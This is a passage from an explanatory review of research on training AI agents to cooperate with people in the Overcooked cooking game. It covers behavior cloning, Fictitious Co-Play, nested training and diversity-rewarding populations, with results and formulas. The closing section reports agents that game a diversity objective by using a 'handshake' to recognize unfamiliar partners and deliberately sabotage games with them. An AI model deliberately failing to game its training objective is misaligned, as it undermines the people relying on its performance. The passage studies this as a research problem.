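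The researchers then tested the clones in five kitchens, from very easy to very hard. Two copies of a clone trained from random weights never delivered a soup in any of them. The clones of 2019 did much better, but each worked in only one kitchen and had hand-designed features to describe it, while a clone for arbitrary kitchens has to learn from the raw map. Clones that started from self-play weights delivered soups and scored much closer to the simulated human. Freezing all but the last layer helped a little more, mainly in the harder kitchens.

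The cross-entropy loss did not reflect this difference. On the test kitchens, it averaged 1.60 for the clone with random starting weights, 1.70 for the one with self-play weights, and 1.61 for the version with frozen layers. The simulated human waits so often that a clone can get a low loss by putting a high probability on waiting. The clone with random starting weights did this to excess and learned little about cooking. So a low loss doesn't guarantee that a clone is a useful training partner.

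Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated human in almost all of the five kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. They tended to stay out of its way, while self-play agents often forced it to change its route. The self-play agents still outscored those trained with ordinary clones, so training with a poor enough human model was worse than training without one.

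The simulated human favors the method because it is an efficient cook that pauses a lot, which is close to what the method assumes about people. Preliminary runs with two other simulated humans, which also made mistakes in their movements and choice of tasks, gave similar results, but all three were variations on the same planner. The self-play weights could also bring back the problem that cloning was meant to solve. If the self-play agent has learned a convention that people don't share, the clone may follow it wherever the recordings don't correct it. Training in many kitchens probably reduces this risk, because habits that suit only one kitchen are of little use, but only a study with people could show by how much.

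### One clone for many people

The second weakness is that one clone has to represent everyone, which more data would not fix. In the two-pot kitchen, where players score 10 for meeting at the top pot and 8 for meeting at the bottom one, the recordings show people choosing the top pot 40% of the time. Everyone might switch between the pots, or four people in ten might always use the top pot while the other six always use the bottom one. Unless the clone's input distinguishes the two groups, it minimizes its loss in both cases by choosing the top pot with probability 0.4 every time, which in the second case matches nobody in the recordings.

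The difference matters when the agent must choose before it sees where its partner is going. With the blended clone, its best strategy is always to use the bottom pot, which averages 4.8. Each of the clone's choices is an independent draw, so training with it never rewards the agent for remembering earlier ones. With real people of two fixed types, the first choice reveals the type. From the second choice on, the agent could match everyone and average 8.8, as if it could see where they were going.

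One repair is to train the agent with several human models and give it a memory, so that it can learn to tell them apart. Knott's group trained agents with 20 clones and drew one at random for each game. The agents had recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier timesteps.

But all 20 clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights, so each was still a blend of all the players, and the set did little to represent different people. The researchers had considered making one clone per person but could not collect enough play from each person. Some later methods train a single model with an extra input for the type of player. The 20 clones may have helped in another way, since each has its own odd reactions to unfamiliar situations, and an agent gains little by exploiting a reaction that only one partner in 20 shows.

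### Testing agents in hand-written situations

Knott and colleagues also changed how they judged the agents. An average score can hide rare failures, which will eventually turn up if enough people use a system. Software engineers deal with this by writing unit tests, which check a program's response to particular inputs. The researchers wrote similar tests for their cooking agents, using only situations where the right response was clear. They ran each test many times with small changes, such as a different starting position, because a trained agent's behavior can depend on details that shouldn't matter.

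| Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The agent needs an onion, and one is lying on the counter | Pick it up |
| The agent is holding an object that is no use at the moment | Put it down on a counter |
| The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| The agent is in the way of a partner carrying soup | Move aside |
| The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |
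| The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

The last two tests are meant to require memory, since a single moment doesn't show whether a partner has stopped for good.

The researchers tested the agents in four new kitchens. For comparison, they also measured each agent's average score with 20 artificial partners it had not trained with, 10 clones and 10 hand-written planners. They had first tried testing with people, but people's play varied so much that they would have needed a huge sample to learn anything. All the results below therefore come from artificial partners.

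No agent passed more than 65% of the tests. Agents trained with 20 clones did better than agents trained with one, both on the tests and on average score, even though that one clone was the best of the 20. They also clearly outperformed agents trained with 20 planners. Training with 20 varied planners instead of one usually made no difference or made results worse. The researchers did not expect this and aren't sure why it happened, but they suspect the planners differed too much for the agent to learn to play with them all.

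Human recordings also helped without being used to train a clone. When the researchers started training games from situations in the recordings instead of the usual opening position, the agents passed more tests. Their average scores stayed the same if they trained with clones and fell if they trained with planners, so the change would have looked useless or harmful from the average score alone.

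A mixture of ten clones and ten planners gave the highest average score, but the held-out partners were also half clones and half planners, which favors an agent trained with that mixture. The advantage came entirely from one of the four kitchens.

The memory tests are less convincing than the rest. One of the hand-written planners, at its most capable settings, passed 75% of them, more than any trained agent, even though it keeps no record of what its partner has done. An agent that cooks well can evidently pass many of these tests without working out what kind of partner it has. The tests are still useful for finding failures, but they are weak evidence on whether training with 20 clones taught the agents to recognize different partners.

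### When both partners adapt

The third weakness is that the clone's policy stays fixed during play, so the agent gets no practice with a partner who adapts to it. Adding more fixed clones doesn't help, because none of them responds to what the agent did in earlier rounds.

Two partners can also fail to coordinate because both adapt. Suppose two cooks start at different pots and each then copies the other's last choice. They swap pots every round and never meet. If one of them stays at the top pot for two rounds, the other joins in and they earn 10 from then on. But staying put doesn't influence a clone that picks the top pot 40% of the time whatever happens, so an agent trained with that clone can't learn that staying put works.

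Training two adaptive agents together is one remedy, but the agents tend to invent conventions that nobody else knows. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training agents in levels.

They describe the problem as an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. In a partially observable process, the agent can't see the whole state and has to infer the rest from what it observes. The interactive version adds the partner's way of thinking to the hidden part of the state. The agent must work out where the onions are and also what its partner believes and how the partner will react. Since the partner may be reasoning about the agent in turn, this could go on forever, so the researchers stop at a fixed level:

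- Level 0 consists of hand-programmed cooks. Each one makes a single recipe and ignores what its partner does.
- Level 1 agents train with the level-0 cooks and learn to adapt to whichever recipe the partner is making. They stand in for adaptive people.
- The level-2 agent trains with a set of ten level-1 agents and learns how its own actions will change what they do. This is the agent that plays with people.

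Solving an I-POMDP exactly takes far too much computation, so the nested training approximates the solution with ordinary reinforcement learning and a recurrent network that summarizes what has happened so far. The agents on the lower level stay frozen while the next level trains, so the two levels can't develop a private code together. Biswas and colleagues also prove that no such code can arise, but the proof assumes that each agent learns to coordinate perfectly with every partner from the level below, which the trained agents did not quite do.

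The game is a modified Overcooked with three possible recipes. Each needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so the pair fails unless both work on the same recipe, and they can't talk. An episode lasts only 40 timesteps and ends in success if the pair delivers a dish. The same two partners play five episodes in a row, called a round. The agent's memory carries over between episodes, so it can use what it learns about its partner in the first episode to help in the second.

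### Results with artificial partners and with people

Biswas and colleagues first tested the agents with ten new level-1 partners. They also took five existing designs for agents that adapt to their partners and trained each design twice, once with the fixed level-0 cooks and once with adaptive level-1 agents. These are the success rates:

| Agent design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
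|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every design improved, and three of the older ones outscored NestRL's own. The gain therefore seems to come more from the training partners than from the network. However, the same procedure produced both the training and test partners, so an agent that had practiced with level-1 partners was bound to have an advantage. An earlier abstract, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), reported 90% for the nested agent with eight artificial partners and 0% for LIAM, which suggests the exact scores depend heavily on the setup.

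Level-1 agents usually waited to see which recipe their partner was making, while the level-2 agent learned to choose first and did so in about 80% of episodes. The older designs, when trained with fixed partners, chose first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and pairs often got stuck waiting for each other. In the level-2 agent's games, however, success did not depend significantly on who chose first.

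In a harder version, each partner could make only two of six recipes, and the agent had to find out which. The nested agent succeeded in 77% of episodes and the older designs in 28% to 41%. The older designs trained only with fixed partners here, so the gap could come from the design, the training, or both. The researchers also tested an agent built on the language model GPT-6.1, which had not practiced the game but could use ready-made skills such as chopping. It succeeded in 89% of episodes when its partner could make every recipe, more than NestRL, but in only 33% of episodes in the harder version.

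Biswas's group then ran a study with 25 real people, each of whom played two rounds with the nested agent and two with PACE. The pair delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE ($p=.024$). Over the five episodes of a round, the success rate rose with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also rated the nested agent as more adaptive (4.42 vs. 2.56 on a seven-point scale). The significance test compared each person's results with one agent to the same person's results with the other, so it avoids the 2019 study's mistake of treating every game as independent.

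This is the only one of the three repairs with published results from real people, and that evidence has some gaps. The version of PACE tested with people had trained only with fixed partners, even though nested training had raised PACE's score with artificial partners to 83%. The study therefore can't show that NestRL's design is better than PACE's. The participants had also practiced with rule-based partners after reading that a partner might prefer particular recipes. This may have taught them to watch and follow, which suits an agent that tends to choose first.

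The method assumes that people adapt by reasoning about what their partner will do, though Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes adapt in other ways, or irrationally. The training uses no human data, and the study did not include a clone-trained agent, so it does not show whether an adaptive partner without human data is better than a fixed one with it. The researchers plan to base some of the level-1 partners on human data, which would combine adaptation with human data.

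## Fictitious Co-Play: self-play partners of different skill instead of human data

The 2019 experiment left open whether the cloned human model helped because it resembled people or because it was varied and made mistakes. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents with partners that were varied and made mistakes but were created without human recordings. They named the method Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) after fictitious self-play, in which an agent learns a competitive game by training against earlier versions of itself. In a study with 114 people, the FCP agent scored higher than an agent trained with a human clone, and people liked it slightly better.

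### Building the partners, then training the agent

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained 32 agents by self-play, each separately from the others. All 32 had the same network design and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Each agent trained for a billion timesteps, and the program saved a copy every 10 million, or 100 checkpoints per agent. The researchers kept three of them:

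- the untrained network, which acts more or less at random
- the checkpoint whose reward came closest to half of the final reward
- the fully trained agent

This gives 96 partners. The weaker ones cost no extra training, because they are by-products of training the strong ones.

In the second stage, a new agent learns a best response to the whole set. The program draws a partner at random for each game. If $\mu_{i,k}$ is checkpoint $k$ of self-play agent $i$, training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average return

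$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{k=1}^{3}S(\pi,\mu_{i,k})$$

The agent isn't told which partner it has, but its network has a memory, so it can infer the partner's skill and habits from what the partner did earlier in the game.

### Seeds for conventions, checkpoints for skill

Strouse's group wanted the agent to cope with people who follow different conventions, such as going clockwise or counterclockwise around a kitchen, and who differ widely in skill.

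The seeds are there to supply the conventions, because agents trained separately by self-play often settle on different ones.

Nothing guarantees this, however. *PopGen* (2026), a later paper on partner populations, describes a game in which two players have to meet at one of four landmarks. It reports that sets of four self-play agents covered only 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in one set all four agents chose the same one. Four agents choosing independently and evenly would cover about 2.7, so the average is close to chance. If 32 agents chose that way, they would almost never miss a landmark. Conventions that self-play rarely finds are a more serious problem. If only one run in 20 settles on a particular convention, a set of 32 agents has an 81% chance of including it, and a set of four has a 19% chance.

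The differences in skill come from the checkpoints. A half-trained agent knows some of the recipe but is slow and makes mistakes. An untrained agent wanders, gets in the way and delivers nothing, so the new agent has to do all the cooking. Playing with either one leads to situations that two expert agents would never reach. But a checkpoint tends to share whatever conventions it has with the agent it came from, so saving more checkpoints adds few new conventions.

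### Why the partners stay frozen

The partners' networks stay frozen during the second stage, so only the new agent can adapt. If the partners also adapted, the pair could settle on a private convention, as in self-play.

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with population play, in which 32 agents train together in random pairs and all of them keep learning. Population play starts with as many seeds as FCP but tends to lose the variety. The two-pot kitchen, where a pair earns 10 for meeting at the top pot and 8 for meeting at the bottom one, shows why. If more than 4/9 of the agents go to the top pot, an agent that commits to a pot in advance earns more at the top, so training moves the remaining agents there too. Soon every agent uses the top pot, and the population is no more varied than one self-play agent and its copy.

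Now suppose the partners are frozen, with half always going to the top pot and half always going to the bottom. An agent that always goes to the top earns 5 on average, while one that watches its partner and follows earns 9, so training rewards following. The agent learns this without any information about people, and following also earns the maximum of 8.8 with the person who uses the top pot 40% of the time.

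The agent would need this information if it had to choose before seeing where its partner was going. With the frozen half-and-half set, its best choice is the top pot, which earns 5 compared with 4 for the bottom pot, but with the person it would do better to choose the bottom pot. Training with artificial partners can teach an agent to respond to what it sees, but not how often real people do one thing rather than another.

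### What the checkpoints and the extra seeds contribute

Before recruiting people, the researchers tested the agents with three kinds of artificial partner that none of them had trained with: a human proxy, a set of 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network design and amount of training, and a handful of untrained agents. The FCP agent delivered more soups than the self-play, population-play and clone-trained agents with all three. The last two tests favored the FCP agent, since it had trained with agents of the same kinds. The test with the human proxy favored the clone-trained agent, which had trained with a similar clone, but it still scored lower than the FCP agent.

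Strouse's group then changed the training set to see which kind of variety mattered. In one version they removed the untrained and half-trained checkpoints and kept only the 32 experts. In another they varied the partners' networks, giving some a memory and others none, and some wide layers and others narrow ones. These are the average deliveries in games of 540 timesteps, across all five layouts:

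| Test partner | FCP | Experts only | FCP with varied networks | Experts only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When trained without the weaker checkpoints, the agent made fewer than half as many deliveries with the proxy. Varying the networks recovered part of that loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were included.

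Removing the checkpoints also cuts the number of partners from 96 to 32, which could have explained the drop by itself, but a separate test makes that unlikely. The researchers trained FCP agents with different numbers of seeds, keeping three checkpoints of each, and measured deliveries with the proxy. Deliveries were 8.4 with four seeds, 9.1 with eight, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32, 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128. The four-seed agent had only 12 partners but delivered far more than the agent with 32 experts, so differences in skill helped more than a larger number of expert partners. Beyond 32 seeds, the scores differ by no more than the variation between repeated training runs.

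These numbers fit the view that agents fail with people largely because they trained in too few situations. If conflicting conventions were the main obstacle, 32 separately trained expert partners should have helped more than they did.

With an untrained partner that acts at random, the FCP agent's team still delivered 8.6 soups, about four-fifths of its score with the proxy. That average even includes Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. Much of the FCP agent's strength may therefore come from its ability to cook by itself around a clumsy partner, which is individual skill more than coordination. Carroll and colleagues had offered the same explanation for the success of mixed teams in Dota. This skill is still useful with real people, some of whom play badly.

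Fictitious Co-Play trains without human data, but Strouse's group used some to choose its settings. They chose 32 seeds because the score with the proxy, which was built from human recordings, leveled off there.

### The study with 114 people

The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games of 300 timesteps, four on each layout. The five possible partners were the self-play, population-play, clone-trained and FCP agents, and the version of FCP trained only with experts. The program drew four of them at random for each layout. After each pair of games on the same layout, the person rated on a five-point scale which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly.

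People earned a base payment of $4, plus 10 cents for every soup served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups over the 20 games. The bonus gave people a reason to cook, whereas some in 2019 had toyed with their partner instead.

The FCP agent scored highest with people overall, and on each layout it did about as well as the best of the others or better. These are the differences in deliveries:

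| Comparison | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| FCP over clone-trained | $t(1707)=7.8$ | <.001 |
| FCP over population play | $t(1707)=8.2$ | <.001 |
| FCP over self-play | $t(1707)=12.3$ | <.001 |
| Clone-trained over self-play | $t(1707)=4.5$ | <.001 |
| FCP over FCP with experts only | $t(797)=14.4$ | <.001 |

The study used a within-subjects design, so each person played with every kind of agent. A skilled player therefore raised every agent's scores, and the analysis included a term for each person to account for this. This makes a few strong players less likely to distort the comparison than in 2019. The 2021 analysis still treats games as the unit, and it doesn't account for the possibility that some people may play better with particular agents. The difference between FCP and the clone-trained agent is large enough that a stricter analysis would probably reach the same conclusion.

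The study also repeated the main finding of 2019, that a clone-trained agent does better with people than a self-play agent. But the alternative without human data was stronger in 2021 than in 2019.

People also preferred the FCP agent, but their preferences are much weaker evidence. They preferred it to the self-play agent ($p<.001$), the expert-only version ($p=.003$), the population-play agent ($p=.011$) and the clone-trained agent ($p=.047$). Each person gave only 10 ratings, spread over 10 possible pairings of agents, so each pairing received about 114 ratings on average. The paper mentions no correction for testing four preferences at once. A standard correction would require a p-value below .0125, which the comparison with the clone-trained agent would not meet. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred another agent to FCP.

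### Movement and pots

Strouse and colleagues examined the recorded games to see how the agents had coordinated. The FCP agent moved in 35% of timesteps, and it moved more than any other agent on every layout except Forced Coordination. They took this as a sign that it collided with people or got stuck behind them less often. Participants' comments support this interpretation. One wrote that some partners knew to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way."

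People stood still most of the time. By the end of training, a self-play or population-play agent has partners that hardly ever stop, so a motionless person is unfamiliar to it. A clone stands still because the people it imitates do. FCP's weaker checkpoints also spend time doing nothing useful, which may be why they prepared agents well for people, although they weren't designed to resemble them.

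In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured how unevenly each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one pot. People scored 0.14 and the FCP agent 0.11, which means it used one pot about 55.5% of the time. All the other agents used one pot much more than the other. The FCP agent's nearly even pot use and higher game scores suggest that it had avoided the self-play habit of waiting at one pot while the person fills the other. They don't show that it followed the person's choice in any particular game, since an agent that picked pots at random would also use them about equally.

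In 2019, Carroll and colleagues saw their clone-trained agent use both pots, depending on the situation. The same measurement showed that the clone-trained agent of 2021 didn't, so it may not have been as good as the original.

### How much human data the clone had

One likely reason is that the 2021 clone learned from far fewer recordings. Strouse's group recorded five games per layout, compared with 12 to 17 in 2019. As in 2019, half the data went to the training clone, so it learned each layout from the equivalent of two and a half games.

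The paper reports this difference as 12,000 timesteps per layout instead of 18,000, but the 2021 figure counts each timestep twice, once per player, while the 2019 figure counts each timestep once. Five games of 1,200 timesteps come to 6,000 timesteps, so the 2021 data is one-third as large as the 2019 data, rather than two-thirds as the reported figures suggest.

| Per layout | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
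| Recorded games | 12–17 | 5 |
| Timesteps of joint play | about 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Single-player choices | about 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Single-player choices in the training clone's half | about 18,000 | 6,000 |

Counted the same way, the 2021 clones had a third as much data as the 2019 clones. Strouse's group attributed this to limits on data collection and saw no noticeable difference in the clones' performance. Their clones also did not need Carroll's rule for getting unstuck. As in 2019, the clones did worst in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

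However, a clone's own score is a poor guide to its value as a training partner. The researchers stopped training each clone when two copies of it earned the most together, which favors competent play over accurate imitation. Each layout also had records from only about five players, so a clone can have seen only a few styles of play. And the paper doesn't mention starting the clone-trained agent with self-play, which Carroll's group had needed to do on most layouts to keep the agent from leaving the work to the clone. If Strouse's group skipped this step, the agent may have had the same problem, although training one agent on all five layouts, including one where nobody can succeed alone, might have reduced it.

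Strouse and colleagues say that collecting human data is onerous and expensive and can raise privacy concerns. In Overcooked, at least, the cost was small. The 25 recorded games come to 100 minutes of play at five timesteps per second, the speed of their user study. The players' time would have cost about $110 at the rate they paid the study's participants. The study recorded 38 hours of people playing with agents. FCP, by contrast, needs 32 training runs of a billion timesteps each before the final agent can start to learn. Human data would be more expensive for games or jobs that take people longer to learn and play, but so would artificial partners.

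### Does the result make human data unnecessary?

The study shows that training without human data can work better than training with one clone made from a few recordings. Carroll's group had left open whether varied partners were enough, and doubted it partly because their population of three agents did no better than self-play. But in these five kitchens, partners made without recordings gave an agent most of what it needed to do well with people. In 2021, population play with 32 agents did significantly better than self-play, and Strouse's group suggests that the small population of 2019 may have lost its variety.

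It is harder to conclude that human data has nothing to add, because the FCP agent trained with 96 partners and the clone-trained agent with one. The comparison therefore changes both the source of the partners and their number. Knott's group had already found that training with 20 clones beats training with one, at least when the test partners are artificial. A fairer test would compare FCP with training on a varied set of clones, using the same amount of human data as in 2019, or would add clones to FCP's set of partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but didn't try it.

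People's preferences are also evidence for the value of human data. The clone-trained agent and the population-play agent delivered about the same number of soups with people, yet people preferred the clone-trained agent ($p=.003$). This result is statistically stronger than people's preference for FCP over the clone-trained agent. Training with an imitation of people, even one based on so little play, made the agent a more pleasant partner in some way that the score didn't measure and the study doesn't explain.

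The ranking has also not been the same in every study. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in a more complex kitchen, an agent trained with a behavior-cloned partner did better with people than agents trained by FCP or either of two related methods.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Researchers have to decide by hand how many partners to train, how they should differ and which checkpoints to keep. Strouse and colleagues warn that this takes time and lets the researchers' own assumptions shape the agent. Using an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained checkpoint worked well in Overcooked, but they have no general rule for choosing checkpoints. A more complex game may also have so many strategies that covering them would take an impractically large number of random seeds. Strouse and colleagues propose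 automating the search for partners, for example with training objectives that reward partners for behaving differently from one another.

FCP also needs a known and fixed reward. All the partners train on that reward, so even the weak ones pursue the same goal, while a person may have a different one. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup is the efficient choice, and an FCP agent whose training partners all cook it ruins the plan of a person who would rather make tomato soup. Training partners from more seeds wouldn't help, because nothing in the reward would lead self-play to produce a cook that avoids onions. Recordings of people could reveal such a preference without anyone having to anticipate it. Strouse's group concedes that where a task's reward fits badly with how people approach the task, any method without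 human data may produce poor partners.

The 2021 study covers only one game, and its agents trained in the same five kitchens where they later played with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) later built an FCP population for Hanabi from 36 agents with four checkpoints each. Zhang and colleagues still use seeds and checkpoints to create their partners, but they also tested FCP in a simple game where two players have to meet at one of two goals. The FCP agent did well when the goals stayed where they had been in training but failed when the goals moved, even with a familiar partner.

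## Populations trained to be different from one another

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance for its variety of conventions, because nothing in the training rewards the partners for differing. Several methods add such a reward. Most of them train a population of agents $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ to maximize their average self-play score plus a weighted measure $D$ of how much they differ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(\pi_i,\pi_i)+\alpha\,D(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

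A final agent then trains with the finished population before playing with people. The methods differ mainly in how they define $D$. A poor definition can fill the population with partners whose differences no person would notice, or with partners that no person would resemble.

### Why separate training runs agree

Training runs with different random seeds have the same reward, and each run builds on the behavior that first earns it. A convention that an untrained agent can find by chance in many ways will therefore appear in most runs.

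*PopGen*, for example, trained 20 self-play agents in Overcooked from different seeds and paired each with a copy of itself. On average, 80% of the steps these pairs completed toward making a soup were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and the pairs served almost no soup. An agent that trains with such a population rarely meets a partner who handles the dishes. The result probably overstates the problem, since agents that never learned to serve soup can't have learned different ways of serving it. The self-play agents that Strouse's group trained did learn to serve.

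### Rewarding different courses of play

Trajectory Diversity, which Andrei Lupu and three coauthors proposed in 2021, rewards agents for producing different games. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions in a game. Let $P_i(\tau)$ be the probability that agent $i$ and its copy produce that sequence, and let $\bar P(\tau)$ be the average of these probabilities over the population. The method measures difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

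$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\tau}P_i(\tau)\log\frac{P_i(\tau)}{\bar P(\tau)}$$

The divergence is zero if all the agents play alike, and it reaches its maximum of $\log n$ if no two agents ever produce the same game. (The full method also discounts actions within a trajectory, which the formula leaves out.) In the two-pot kitchen, the divergence is 0 if both agents always use the top pot, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if one always uses the top pot and the other always uses the bottom pot.

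But two agents also score 0.69 if both always use the top pot and one walks to it around the left side of a table while the other goes around the right. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) make this objection to every measure that compares behavior without using the reward. They describe two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but take different routes. If the pairs swap members, they cook as well as before, so an agent that can work with one pair can probably work with the other.

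They show the consequence in a small game called Blind Bandits, where two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many policies, all compatible with one another, lead to one of the payoffs, while the other payoff requires a single convention that is incompatible with the rest. When the researchers trained agents with a bonus for choosing different actions in the same state, the agents typically all reached the first payoff, because they could earn the bonus by getting there in different ways without finding the convention that leads to the other.

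### Adding the entropy of the average policy

Maximum Entropy Population training compares actions instead of whole games. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, first average the policies of all the agents in the population:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. The population entropy in state $s$ is the entropy of this average policy:

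$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

Each agent plays with a copy of itself and receives the game's reward plus $-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ for each action it takes. The bonus is largest for actions that are rare in the population as a whole. An action that the average policy chooses 90% of the time earns a bonus of about $0.1\alpha$, while one it chooses 5% of the time earns about $3\alpha$.

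Zhao's group had started from a more direct measure, the average entropy of the individual policies plus the average divergence between every pair of them. That measure has no upper limit, which can destabilize training, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the population size. They proved that population entropy never exceeds the direct measure, so raising it also raises the direct measure's guaranteed minimum. Population entropy is bounded, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

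However, population entropy combines two quite different things. As *PopGen* points out, it is the sum of how random the agents are individually and how much they disagree:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{H}(\pi_i)+\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

Here the divergence compares the agents' action probabilities in a single state. Three possible populations for the two-pot kitchen, where a pair earns 10 for meeting at the top and 8 at the bottom, show the difference:

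| Population of two agents | Average self-play score | Individual randomness | Disagreement | Population entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always use the top pot | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One always uses the top, one the bottom | 9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both pick a pot at random | 4.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The second and third populations earn the same bonus, although only the second contains two conventions. In this game, the second also earns more reward, because a pair that chooses randomly loses half its points. In Overcooked, many random actions, such as putting an onion down on the wrong counter, reduce the score only a little, so an agent can collect much of the bonus by acting erratically.

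The population entropies that Zhao and colleagues list suggest that this happened. With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.02 or less, the bonus changed the entropy only slightly and sometimes lowered it. With a weight of 0.04 in Counter Circuit, the entropy rose to 1.791. The maximum for six actions is $\ln 6$, or about 1.792, so the average policy was almost completely random. Some of that randomness must have come from within the agents, because each population had five agents, and if each always took a different action, the entropy would reach only $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. The researchers describe agents in their videos throwing an onion into a random spot or passing two plates in a row.

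Such agents may still be useful as training partners, as the weaker checkpoints in Fictitious Co-Play were. But if they help because they are erratic, the population does not need to contain many conventions.

### Practicing most with the hardest partners

Zhao's group also changed how the final agent trains. If it meets every partner equally often, it can raise its average score by improving with the easy ones and neglecting the rest. They therefore rank the partners from 1, the one with which the agent currently scores highest, to $n$, the one with which it scores lowest, and choose partner $i$ with probability

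$$p_i=\frac{r_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j r_j^{\beta}}$$

where $r_i$ is the partner's rank. With five partners and $\beta=1$, the agent plays with the hardest one in a third of its games and with the easiest in a fifteenth. Setting $\beta$ to 0 makes all partners equally likely.

On all five layouts, the agent scored higher with the human proxy than agents trained by self-play, Trajectory Diversity or Fictitious Co-Play did. Its score dropped when the researchers removed either the entropy bonus or the ranking. They kept three checkpoints of each agent in the population, as in Fictitious Co-Play, so their method mostly extends that one.

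Their version of Fictitious Co-Play used ten seeds, twice as many as their own population, but in the original study scores with the proxy kept rising up to 32 seeds. The comparison supports the claim that the entropy bonus makes a small population more useful, but a full-sized Fictitious Co-Play population might have done as well.

Zhao and colleagues tested the agents with people recruited on Mechanical Turk, following the 2019 procedure, with each person playing with only one kind of agent. Averaged over the five layouts, the maximum-entropy agent scored higher than the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or Trajectory Diversity, and about as high as two people playing together. It also scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents, but the researchers took those two agents' scores from the 2019 study instead of testing them again. People recruited two years apart may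 differ in skill or effort, so this part of the comparison is weaker. The researchers' list of competing methods does not include a clone-trained agent.

In Coordination Ring, the maximum-entropy agent delivered soup clockwise or counterclockwise depending on where the person stood, while the self-play agent used only one direction. The 2019 clone-trained agent had adapted in a similar way, but its training relied on recordings of people playing.

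### Making the partners incompatible

LIPO, which Rujikorn Charakorn and two coauthors published in 2023, uses the game's reward to decide whether two agents really differ. If two agents score well together, their differences probably don't matter for coordination. If each scores well with its copy but they score badly together, they follow different conventions. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, give the objective for agent $j$, which in the notation used here is

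$$S(\pi_j,\pi_j)-\lambda\max_{k\neq j}S(\pi_j,\pi_k)$$

The second term is the agent's cross-play score with the member of the population it works with best. (The full version adds the scores from both starting positions.) Suppose the population in the two-pot kitchen already contains an agent that uses the top pot, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A second top-pot agent gets $10-0.5\times10=5$, whichever route it walks. An agent that uses the bottom pot gets $8-0=8$, so training favors the new convention even though it scores lower in the game.

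Sarkar and colleagues derive a similar objective from what a population is for. Suppose every new partner could play with whichever member of the population $\mathcal{P}$ suits them best. The expected score would be

$$C(\mathcal{P})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}S(\pi,\mu)\Big]$$

where the average is over the partners $\mu$ that an agent will eventually meet. If $p(\pi_{\text{new}})$ is the probability that a future partner plays exactly like a new member, adding that member raises the score by at least

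$$p(\pi_{\text{new}})\Big(S(\pi_{\text{new}},\pi_{\text{new}})-\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}S(\pi_{\text{new}},\pi)\Big)$$

If four people in ten always use the top pot and six always use the bottom, a population with only a top-pot agent scores $0.4\times10=4$. Adding a bottom-pot agent raises this by $0.6\times8=4.8$, to 8.8.

The training objective includes the part in parentheses but omits $p(\pi_{\text{new}})$, because without human data the researchers have no estimate of how often people play a particular way. The objective therefore gives a convention that nobody uses the same weight as one that half of all people use.

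### Partners that sabotage the game

Worse, leaving out that probability lets an agent earn a low cross-play score without having a new convention, by recognizing unfamiliar partners and deliberately failing with them. In an Overcooked example from Sarkar's group, a cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. If the partner picks it up, the partner must be a copy, and the two cook normally. Otherwise, the cook ruins the game. The researchers call such a signal a handshake.

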